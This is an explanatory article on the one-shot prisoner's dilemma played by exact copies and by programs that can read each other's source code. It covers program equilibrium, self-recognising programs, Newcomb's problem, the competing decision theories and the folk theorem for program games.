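# The Prisoner's Dilemma Between Copies and Between Programs That Can Read Each Other

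## What is the prisoner's dilemma when each player can read the other's program?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole, but if both stay silent, they get only token sentences.

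Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since studied a variant in which each player submits a computer program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. Under these rules, two purely selfish players can sustain cooperation in a game they play only once. A related question, which is older and harder to settle, is what a player should do against an exact copy of itself.

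### The one-shot game

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. "One-shot" means the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the following payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
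| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs in the table work as if each player chose either to take 1 for themselves or to give 2 to the other. Two givers get 2 each, two takers get 1 each, and a taker who meets a giver gets 3. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the dilemma this way in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), but with a gift of 3 instead of 2.

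If Column plays C, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column plays D, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. D is better by one unit in both cases, so it strictly dominates C. The same holds for Column. Howard thinks dominance is the most powerful argument for D, but he lists two others. The first is that D is the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 while C may yield 0. The second is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. At (C, C) either player gains by switching to D, and at (C, D) or (D, C) the cooperator does. At (D, D) a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

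The dominance argument depends only on the ranking of the payoffs. The lone defector must get the most, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then the lone cooperator. The sizes of the payoffs matter when players randomise, because they must then compare averages. With the numbers above, two players who tossed a coin to decide which of them would exploit the other would average 1.5 each, less than the 2 each they would get from mutual cooperation.

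The argument compares Row's two payoffs within a single column of the table, so it assumes that Column's move stays fixed while Row's varies. That assumption is reasonable for prisoners in separate cells, but not when Column's move comes from a program that has read Row's program.

### The program game

In the modified game, each player writes a program. A computer runs Row's program with the text of Column's program as input, and runs Column's with the text of Row's. Each program outputs C or D, and the players receive the payoffs that the table assigns to those two moves.

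Formally, let P be the set of permitted programs, and for two programs p and q in P let p(q) be the move that p outputs after reading q. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs in the table to Row and Column. If Row submits p and Column submits q, the players receive

U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p)) and U₂(p, q) = u₂(p(q), q(p)).

If the programs randomise, U₁ and U₂ are expected payoffs. Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution concept in *Program Equilibrium*. A pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if no other program p′ in P gives Row more than U₁(p, q) against q, and no other program q′ gives Column more than U₂(p, q) against p. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

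The simplest programs ignore their input. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the one that always plays C CooperateBot and the one that always plays D DefectBot. If P contained only these two, the program game would have the same payoff table as the original game, with the moves renamed. If P also contains CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text, DefectBot is no longer the best choice against every opponent. Against CliqueBot, DefectBot earns 1 and a second CliqueBot earns 2, so a pair of CliqueBots is a new program equilibrium. A pair of DefectBots is still an equilibrium as well, because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot.

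The player and the program are easy to confuse. The player has preferences over the payoffs and chooses a program once, before anything runs, and the program then executes its instructions with no stake in the result. In the interview, Filan remarks that the earliest programs in this literature don't compute expected utilities at all; they compare two texts and output a move. So when such a program outputs C against a cooperating opponent, the fact that D would have earned 3 doesn't show that the player chose badly. A program that output D would have been a different program, and the opponent would have read a different text. Whether the player chose well depends on how the whole program does against the other player's program.

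The game uses programs rather than "strategies that respond to the other player's strategy" because there is no complete set of such strategies. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, proves this with a diagonal argument. Suppose that a set S contained every rule for answering each member of S with C or D. Each rule s in S would then prescribe some answer to s itself. Another rule answers each s with the opposite of what s prescribes against itself. This rule differs from every member of S in at least one answer, so it is not in S, which contradicts the assumption that S contained every rule. Programs avoid the contradiction because they are response rules written as finite texts in a fixed language, and most response rules cannot be written that way.

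A program's text is distinct from the response rule that the text defines. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, use separate notation for the two, since many different texts can define the same rule and no algorithm can decide in general whether two texts do. A program receives the text as input and can learn about its opponent's behaviour only by working it out from that text.

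### Programs that never halt

A program may also run forever and output nothing, in which case the table assigns no payoffs. The rules have to cover this case, because a referee cannot reliably screen out such programs in advance. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program halts (the halting problem). Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts. If a player's program still fails to determine a move, that player receives a lower payoff than any outcome of the game would give, and the other players receive more. Howard requires an answer within a fixed time or number of steps, and also considers the looser rule that a program must stop eventually.

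A third option is to assign a default move to any program that doesn't output one. If the default is D, a program that loops forever while its opponent cooperates gets a payoff of 3, so looping forever becomes another way to defect. Under Tennenholtz's penalty, the same program would be the worst its author could submit.

### How a program can refer to its own text

Many of the programs in this literature refer to their own code. A program needs its own code to compare it with the opponent's, or to work out what the opponent would do on reading it. Some versions of the game provide this code directly. Van der Hoek and colleagues give every program the text of both programs as input, and Tennenholtz's language has an expression that stands for the program in which it appears.

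No such help is necessary. At first sight it seems to be, because a text cannot contain a complete quotation of itself; the quotation alone would be as long as the whole. The way out is to store half the text and use it twice. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the instruction itself, including the quotation. Programmers call this technique quining. Howard uses the same principle to write a procedure that recognises itself, first in English and then as a working BASIC program. The program has eighteen lines of instructions, followed by the same eighteen lines stored as data and a closing END. It goes through the stored lines twice, rebuilding first the instructions and then the data section, and compares each rebuilt line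 with the corresponding line of the opponent's program. At the first mismatch it prints "Different Program" and stops.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that this trick works in general. For anything that can be computed from a program's text, some program computes it from its own text. Each player's program therefore needs only the opponent's code as input. The theorem has a counterpart for logical formulas, the diagonal lemma, and Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both.

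Several people reached this setting separately. Robert Axelrod's tournaments, published in 1980, had already used programs as players, but the games were repeated and the programs could not read each other's code; one entrant tried to recognise a copy of itself from the first 56 moves. In 1984 R. Preston McAfee wrote an unpublished paper that described a self-recognising program and applied it to the dilemma. Binmore, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), imagined players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which exchange their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a machine's full description) before play. Binmore nevertheless held that cooperation in the one-shot dilemma is irrational, as Barasz and colleagues point out. Howard took the idea of recognising types of player from Binmore, published the BASIC program in 1988, and learned of McAfee's paper only as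 his own was going to press. Ariel Rubinstein covered the subject in a 1998 textbook. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper formulated it as an equilibrium between submitted programs, and most later work starts from that formulation.

### Who guarantees the code?

A sceptic may object that this is no longer the prisoner's dilemma, because Tucker's prisoners cannot show each other how they will decide. Displaying a program is also useless unless somebody guarantees that it is the program that will run. Without that guarantee, Row could display CliqueBot and secretly run DefectBot. If Column really had submitted CliqueBot, Column's program would find a match and output C, and Row would collect 3. But Column can foresee this and will ignore the display, so both players defect as before. Wärneryd similarly points out that players who report their own strategies would have reason to lie.

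In biology, a gene might give its carriers both a visible mark, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help others with the mark. Mutants that had the beard but didn't help others would then prosper. Howard observes that recognition by source code escapes this problem because the label is the gene itself, so it can't be counterfeited. This is true only if the displayed code is guaranteed to be the code that runs. Otherwise, a player could display a cooperative program and run a different one.

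The objection is correct that the program game is a different game built on top of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table inside it is unchanged, and D still dominates C there for anyone who picks a move directly. Howard claims a solution only for the new formulation. The guarantee is therefore one of the game's rules, and results about program games apply only where something provides it. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer does this by running the programs that the players submit. He adds that this computer need not have any power to carry out the moves, so the game also requires a second guarantee, that each player makes the move their program outputs.

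The closest real-world equivalent to these programs is probably the legal contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional commitments, describes a contract as a pair of promises, each binding only if the other party is bound too. Its other example is a retailer's promise to match a competitor's price. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations, and compares a country's constitution to source code that other countries can read. He also says that trading firms are unlikely to reveal how their software works, because they compete for the same money. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer list AI agents, mutually transparent institutions and commitments as things that program games can model.

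### Readable programs, one-sided access and copies

In the program game proper, each program can read the other, and each player may submit any program. The two programs may be identical, but the rules don't require them to be.

Suppose that Column's program can read Row's, but Row's cannot read Column's. Row's move is then fixed, and Column's best reply to any fixed move is D. Row can work this out and defects too, so one-sided reading does not produce cooperation by itself. Row has a reason to cooperate if Column first commits, in a way Row can verify, to a program that copies whatever move Row's program makes, because Row then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Howard calls this copying rule TAT-FOR-TAT and gives it to a program on a computer fast enough to always work out the slower opponent's move in time. Economists have long studied such arrangements as Stackelberg games,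 in which a leader commits and a follower then makes the best reply. Oesterheld's everyday example is an auctioneer who publishes the rule for picking the winner while the bidders disclose nothing.

A player who is certain that the opponent is an exact duplicate in exactly the same situation can infer, without reading any code, that both will make the same move. Howard compares them to two good students who work the same sum and must arrive at the same answer. This argument assumes that the players are identical, whereas in the program game a program has to check. The cases overlap when both players have the same program, and Howard considers the complaint that such players are really one individual, so that no game takes place between them. He answers that a program could inspect only the subroutine that its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if that part matched its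 own. The two programs could then differ in everything else they do, much as twins are separate people.

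## Should a player cooperate with an exact copy of itself?

Suppose that two players run the same deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. Both receive identical inputs, both know all this, and each cares only about its own payoff. The case for cooperating, known as the symmetry argument, has four steps:

1. Both players follow the same procedure from the same starting point, so they make the same move.
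2. The outcomes (C, D) and (D, C) therefore cannot occur, which leaves (C, C) and (D, D).
3. Each player gets 2 at (C, C) and 1 at (D, D).
4. So each player should choose C.

The first step requires identical inputs as well as identical code, because a program that learned whether it was playing as Row or as Column could cooperate in one role and defect in the other. Given the set-up, the first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is controversial because the dominance argument for D seems to apply to copies as much as to strangers.

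### Superrationality

Howard traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport, who suggested it in 1966 without pressing it and later supported a different solution. In 1977, Lawrence Davis discussed a version in which the players are alike because both are rational, not because one is a copy of the other. Douglas Hofstadter restated the argument in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called the reasoning superrationality.

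A superrational player assumes that all superrational players will reach the same answer to a symmetric problem, so it picks the answer that would be best for it if they all chose the same one. In the prisoner's dilemma, that answer is to cooperate, but it still defects against an opponent who does not reason this way. Howard notes that most entrants in a tournament Hofstadter ran seem to have accepted the dominance argument, since they defected.

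The answer both players reach may also be a probability. If each cooperates with probability x, using separate coins, each averages 2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)², which simplifies to 1 + x. This is highest at x = 1, so superrational players always cooperate. If the lone defector's payoff were 10 instead of 3, the average would be 1 + 8x − 7x², which peaks at x = 4/7. Each player would then average about 3.29, compared with 2 from certain cooperation. Exact copies could not use this solution without separate sources of randomness, because a coin simulated inside the program would land the same way for both.

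### Does matching imply cooperating?

Symmetry guarantees only that exact copies make the same move. Two DefectBots are exact copies, and both defect. In Howard's example, two students who work the same sum will both get the right answer, but we can't work out the answer just from knowing that they will agree. Similarly, if defection is the right answer to the prisoner's dilemma, two flawless reasoners will both defect.

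This is a particular problem for versions that start from shared rationality. The essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if both players are rational, their procedures for making this decision are replicas of each other, even if the players differ in height or taste. But people who disagree about the dilemma disagree about which procedure is rational, so assuming that both players follow the rational one doesn't settle which move they make.

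To get from matching to cooperating, the argument must also assume that a player comparing its two moves should suppose that the copy's move varies with its own. Binmore (2015) rejects this assumption in *Why all the fuss?*, which defends the standard analysis and calls attempts to refute it fallacious. Suppose both copies are about to cooperate, and one asks what would happen if it defected instead. Binmore argues that this player is imagining a departure from what the two have in common, and so imagining that it is no longer a copy. The other player would still cooperate, and the defector would get 3. If the two really cannot choose separately, Binmore would say that they are not playing the prisoner's dilemma, since that game has two players who choose independently.

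The first part of Binmore's objection works well against shared rationality. Two people may reach the same conclusion even though, if one had concluded otherwise, the other might not have. The objection is weaker against copies of a deterministic program. We can imagine such a copy defecting in two ways. A fault could change its move alone, as Binmore's objection assumes, or the program could output D, in which case both copies defect, as the symmetry argument assumes. Whether or not the game still counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy has two moves available and needs to pick one.

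Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the disagreement to what a player believes would happen if it chose differently. Here a choice is rational if, given the player's preferences and beliefs, no other available choice would turn out better. It is therefore rational to play C for a player who believes "if I play C, so will the other, and if I play D, so will the other." Bonanno models this player with two possible states, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. In the first state, the player believes that both cooperate, but also that both would defect if it defected. These beliefs are logically coherent.

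To exclude them, one has to add a condition of independence: the player must consider the same opponent moves possible whichever move it supposes it will make itself. A player that expects its opponent to cooperate must then still expect this when it supposes that it will defect, so defecting looks better. Bonanno quotes the philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker for the view that causal independence is part of the definition of a simultaneous-move game.

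Copies satisfy causal independence, since neither affects the other. Bonanno's condition is more demanding, because it also forbids a player to treat its own move as a sign of the other's. Under this condition, a player who knows it faces an exact copy would have to take seriously an outcome, (D, C), that it knows is impossible. But showing that cooperation is rational under the permissive definition proves little by itself. Bonanno points out that, under the same definition, it was rational for people to sell their homes because they believed a preacher's prediction that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. Defenders of cooperation still have to show that the belief "if I defect, so will my copy" is the right one to act on.

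### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about the same issue through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought to their attention in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

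Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. This supports taking both and corresponds to the dominance argument for D. But nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. This supports taking one box and corresponds to the symmetry argument for C.

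*Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) describes the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) goes further and argues that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Lewis changes the prizes so that each prisoner may take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their own thousand. If both leave the thousand, each gets a million, and if both take it, each gets a thousand. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the thousand is defection.

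Each prisoner can have a thousand dollars. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it. He will get it if and only if the other prisoner does not take the thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that the player will not take the thousand.

Lewis closes this gap by removing what he considers inessential to Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one. The best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. The replica may be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or something much cruder. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament,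 such as the other prisoner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, who argue that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly. Bermúdez worries that a player who is sure of matching the other has already ruled out the unequal outcomes, which are part of what makes the dilemma puzzling. But Lewis's version does not require certainty. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the two ways of reasoning conflict even when the replica is only slightly better than chance at predicting the player's choice, so all four outcomes remain possible.

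### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explains it with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the agent removes the arrows that lead into its own choice, sets that choice to the action, and works out what follows. No arrow runs from one copy's move to the other's, so the probability c that the other copy cooperates is the same whichever move the agent evaluates. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting 2c + 1, so causal decision theory recommends defecting whatever c is.

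An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act that it would be best to learn it had chosen. It evaluates each act using the probability of the other player's move given that act. An exact copy cooperates with probability 1 given that the agent cooperates, and with probability 0 given that the agent defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

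Updateless decision theory also recommends C, for a different reason. Under this theory, an agent should evaluate changes to the output of its decision procedure instead of changes to one physical action, an idea that Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at independently. Since the same procedure determines both players' moves, changing its output to C changes both moves to C. Functional decision theory, a close relative, treats this case the same way. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent also picks a policy without first updating on what it has observed, but that feature doesn't affect this case.

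| Theory | What changes when the player considers another move | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its own move and the effects of that move | 2c | 2c + 1 |
| Evidential | Its own move and whatever that move is evidence for | 2 | 1 |
| Updateless or functional | The output of its procedure, wherever that procedure runs | 2 | 1 |

An old theological example shows how the last two differ. Howard mentions A. J. Ayer's Calvinist, who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. If God has already chosen the saved, and they tend to live well, then abstaining is evidence of being saved, and on a simple evidential calculation that is a reason to abstain. Causal theorists think this is a mistake because abstaining doesn't cause salvation. An updateless agent would agree with them unless God's choice had depended on working out what the agent would decide. An exact copy's move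 does depend on the same decision procedure as the player's, so even if the Calvinist is making a mistake, a player who cooperates with its copy isn't making the same one.

### Can it be right to defect against a perfect copy?

Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. In his version of the dilemma, defecting means taking a thousand dollars. A prisoner's own choice does not affect whether he also gets a million dollars, so taking the thousand leaves him a thousand dollars better off either way.

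A friend who had already seen the copy's move and wanted the player to do well would hope the player chose D, whatever the copy had done, because D dominates C, and the player knows this without asking.

An obvious objection is that copies who cooperate get 2 each, while copies who defect get only 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the two kinds of player had different opportunities. A player whose copy cooperates can get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, while a player whose copy defects can get only 0 or 1. On this view, the cooperators did better because their opponents cooperated, but they still chose the worse of their two options.

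That answer is harder to accept when the players are software. Suppose that someone copies a deterministic program, puts the two copies too far apart to signal each other in time, and gives them exactly the same inputs. A copy that reasons causally and is 99% sure that the other will defect values cooperation at 0.02 and defection at 1.02. But it also knows that if it cooperates, the other will have cooperated too, so it should expect to get 2 from cooperating, not 0.02. A causal theorist can reply that the 0.02 measures what cooperating would bring about, given what the other copy is probably doing, and was never meant to forecast the payoff in that way. The reply is consistent, but the measure gives weight to cooperating alone, which the copy knows cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein reject causal decision theory on similar grounds, since it respects the causal separation of the two moves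 but ignores their logical connection.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, attacks Lewis's conclusion by imagining a perfectly symmetric, deterministic universe. Leslie has a double there who mirrors every movement, so when Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, the double does the same to a second bird. Leslie's throw does not cause the double's, but if Leslie wanted the second bird dead, throwing a stone would guarantee it. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and argues that it is as good as causing for getting things done.

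Leslie then imagines facing a computer replica of himself so accurate that the screen looks like a mirror. When he bites his tongue or waves his arms, the replica does the same. Each has buttons marked CONFESS and DON'T. If both press CONFESS, he gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if both press DON'T, he gets a million. Leslie thinks it would be absurd to press CONFESS on the grounds that it gains an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does.

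To show where the dominance argument goes wrong, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to copy his moves. The payoff table is unchanged, and CONFESS is still better in each column, but pressing it would be foolish because the actor would probably do the same. Leslie is right that dominance reasoning fails when the other player's move does not stay fixed. But Leslie's move causes the actor's, so a causal decision theorist would also press DON'T, and the example does not show that a connection without causation should count in the same way. Leslie also concedes that the double quasi-causes his throw as much as he quasi-causes the double's. This symmetry makes the relation less like ordinary control, but the second bird is still just as certain to die.

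Copies cause trouble for causal reasoning even when no move is dominant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a game in which two players get 0 each if both choose option 1, 1 each if both choose option 2, and 2 each if they choose differently. Perfect duplicates choose the same option, so they can only get 0 or 1, and option 2 seems better. But by causal reasoning, a duplicate should choose option 1 if it expects the other to choose option 2, and option 2 if it expects the other to choose option 1. Once it becomes confident of its own choice, the other option looks more attractive. Schwarz wanted to justify option 2 within causal decision theory but was not sure how.

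The theories come closer to agreeing if the player can act before it is copied. A causal reasoner that could rewrite its own program at that point would make it cooperate with its copies, because the change would cause both copies to cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. If it had not made the change before being copied, it would defect. Soares and Fallenstein hold that cooperating is better even then.

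### Inexact copies

Few real opponents are perfect copies. Suppose the other player's move matches mine with probability p, whichever move I make. If I cooperate, I get 2 when the moves match and 0 when they don't, for an average of 2p. If I defect, I get 1 when they match and 3 when they don't, for an average of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Cooperation is better when 2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4.

| Chance of a match (p) | Average for C (2p) | Average for D (3 − 2p) |
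|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The chance that the other player's move matches mine may depend on which move I make, so Lewis averages the probability of a match given that I cooperate and the probability given that I defect. Suppose the other player is 95% likely to cooperate if I cooperate and 60% likely to defect if I defect. The average is 77.5%, just over the threshold, and the expected payoff is 1.9 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. A high rate of matching among cooperators is not enough if most people cooperate whatever I do, because my move has to make a large enough difference to what I should expect the other player to do.

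Lewis gives the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the standard payoffs, defecting gains a player 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. With Lewis's sums of money, the threshold is only 0.5005. Leslie can therefore say that he would still press DON'T if the imitator failed 49% of the time. DON'T would then bring him an average of 510,000 minutes of freedom, and CONFESS 491,000.

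Evidential decision theorists accept this calculation whatever the source of the correlation, as long as p is their probability given everything else they know. Causal decision theorists accept it only when one player's move influences the other's, as with Leslie's actor. Without such influence, they recommend D for every value of p, including 1.

Updateless and functional decision theorists accept matching moves as a reason to cooperate when the moves match because the other player's move depends on the same decision procedure, or on a prediction of its output. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. An updateless agent should treat the opponent's move as the result of its own procedure and a random event together, which gives an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. They make the same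 point about an artificial agent playing against its programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If two strangers' moves matched just as often, but only because both had grown up in a cooperative town, an updateless agent would not have this reason to cooperate.

That last distinction is easier to draw in examples than in general. Asking what would happen if a deterministic procedure gave a different output means asking about something logically impossible, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory formal method for doing this. An agent would also need to recognise its own procedure in another player, where it might be written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. Even then, it is unclear how supposing a different output for one procedure should affect similar procedures that do not refer to it.

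Human twins are a poor test of the symmetry argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports experiments in which twins cooperated more often than strangers did, but nothing suggests that the twins used the argument to decide. They may have cared more about each other, which would change the payoffs.

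## What does checking for identical code achieve, and where does it break?

In a program game, players don't have to settle how to reason about a copy's move, because they can write the condition for cooperating into the code. CliqueBot does this with a single comparison:

```
CliqueBot(opponent's text):
    if the opponent's text is identical to mine:
        output C
    otherwise:
        output D
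```

Suppose Column submits CliqueBot. If Row submits it too, the texts match, both programs output C, and Row gets 2. If Row submits anything else, the texts differ and Column's program outputs D. Row then gets 1 if its program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. So Row cannot get more than 1 by switching. The same is true for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz gives the same proof for any payoffs ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma.

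The proof holds Column's program fixed and compares the programs Row could submit, as in any test for a Nash equilibrium, and doesn't use the symmetry argument. Column's move changes with Row's choice because Column's program reads Row's text. Even a causal decision theorist who would defect against an exact copy can therefore submit CliqueBot, since the choice of text causes Column's program to output C or D.

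Howard does not assume that the players are rational, or even that a rational choice always exists. He also describes two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. P and Q cooperate when they meet, while two copies of P defect. Cooperation is sustained because each program outputs C only to a text that is certain to output C in return. CliqueBot is unexploitable for the same reason.

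Howard imagines a tournament of five DefectBots and five CliqueBots in which each program plays every other once. A DefectBot scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 against each DefectBot, for a total of 13. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers what happens if successful programs multiply. CliqueBots can invade a population of DefectBots, because they do as well against DefectBots as DefectBots do and better against each other. Nothing can invade a population of CliqueBots, since a newcomer gets at most 1 from each of them.

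### The folk theorem

The same device can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. How many depends on each player's punishment level, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them if they make the best reply. For Row it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the players' strategies, which may be random. In the prisoner's dilemma the punishment level is 1. Column can do nothing worse to Row than defect, and Row then gets 1 by defecting too.

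Tennenholtz's theorem covers program games built on any finite game. For two players, a pair of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players can average those payoffs by randomising independently.
- Each player gets at least their punishment level.

Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games, in which players sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defector in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but a program can read its opponent's code, detect a deviation, and punish it in that same round.

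The proof that the conditions are sufficient starts with any plan that meets them and has both players submit the same program, which contains the whole plan. If the opponent's text is identical, the program plays its player's role in the plan. Otherwise it plays the strategy that holds the opponent to their punishment level. A player who submits a different text therefore gets at most that level, which is no more than the plan gives them.

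The conditions are also necessary. Programs that randomise independently can't produce payoffs that require correlated randomising. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a strategy that secures at least their punishment level on average, whatever the other does. A player who was getting less could do better by switching to a program that ignores its input and plays that strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, that program is DefectBot.

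### An unequal bargain

Suppose the plan is for Row to cooperate 60% of the time and for Column to always cooperate. Row gets 2 in 60% of cases and 3 in the rest, an average of 2.4. Column gets 2 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.2. Column still does better by following the plan, since any other program would bring Column at most 1.

With these payoffs, a player gets 1 for defecting, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y, Row averages (1 − x) + 2y and Column averages (1 − y) + 2x. Row gets at least 1 when x ≤ 2y, and Column does when y ≤ 2x. The players can therefore sustain any pair of cooperation rates in which neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

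| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average | Column's average | Equilibrium possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 60% | 100% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 100% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 40% | 100% | 2.6 | 0.8 | No |
| 20% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Coordinating the random choices would not change the averages here, because they depend only on the two rates. It matters in other games, such as one in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, and both benefit from letting one coin toss decide. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, shows how programs can coordinate without a shared coin. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program, and both programs combine the two strings to choose the pair of moves. The combined string is random if either original is, so neither player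 can bias the result.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that it is no longer the only one. There is now a range of equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't favour mutual cooperation over the others. Two players could be stuck at 20% cooperation even though both would prefer 100%.

Sensible players won't necessarily choose (2, 2), because Row prefers the 50% plan and Column prefers full cooperation. Their conflict of interest is now over which program to submit instead of which move to make. If each submits the program for their own favourite plan, the texts differ and both programs defect.

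### Extra spaces and reordered conditions

Players who agree on the plan can still fail to cooperate. If both submit CliqueBot but one types an extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 1. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Those two programs also defect against each other.

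Howard noted in 1988 that adding spaces creates new types of program that cooperate within their type but not across types, "although the differences between types are minute". If five of the ten places in his tournament went to CliqueBots with the extra space and five to CliqueBots without it, each would score 13, whereas ten identical CliqueBots would score 18 each. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

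The players can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed text does best by submitting it too. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, still judges the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Oesterheld accepts that people can sometimes talk and settle on a program, but this is much harder if they write their programs at different times, or if the programs do much more than play one simple game.

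### Looser comparisons

Howard's method compares only the subroutines that play the dilemma, so the rest of the two programs can differ, but the subroutines must still match character for character. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, that the programmers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other. Adding an opponent to the list also changes the program's own text, so the listed programs must accept the new version.

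Nakayama's solution is to recognise families of programs. An ancestor's descendants might be all the programs made by adding instructions that don't affect what it does. A "kin-recognition player" cooperates exactly when it and its opponent share an ancestor, which an algorithm can check. This allows cooperation among infinitely many different texts, so an extra space would no longer prevent it. But programs from different families still defect against each other.

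A program could also measure how similar its opponent's code is to its own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) prompted language models to write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. In a one-shot game, an opponent could easily exploit a test based only on similarity of text by copying the program and changing only the line that outputs C so that it outputs D.

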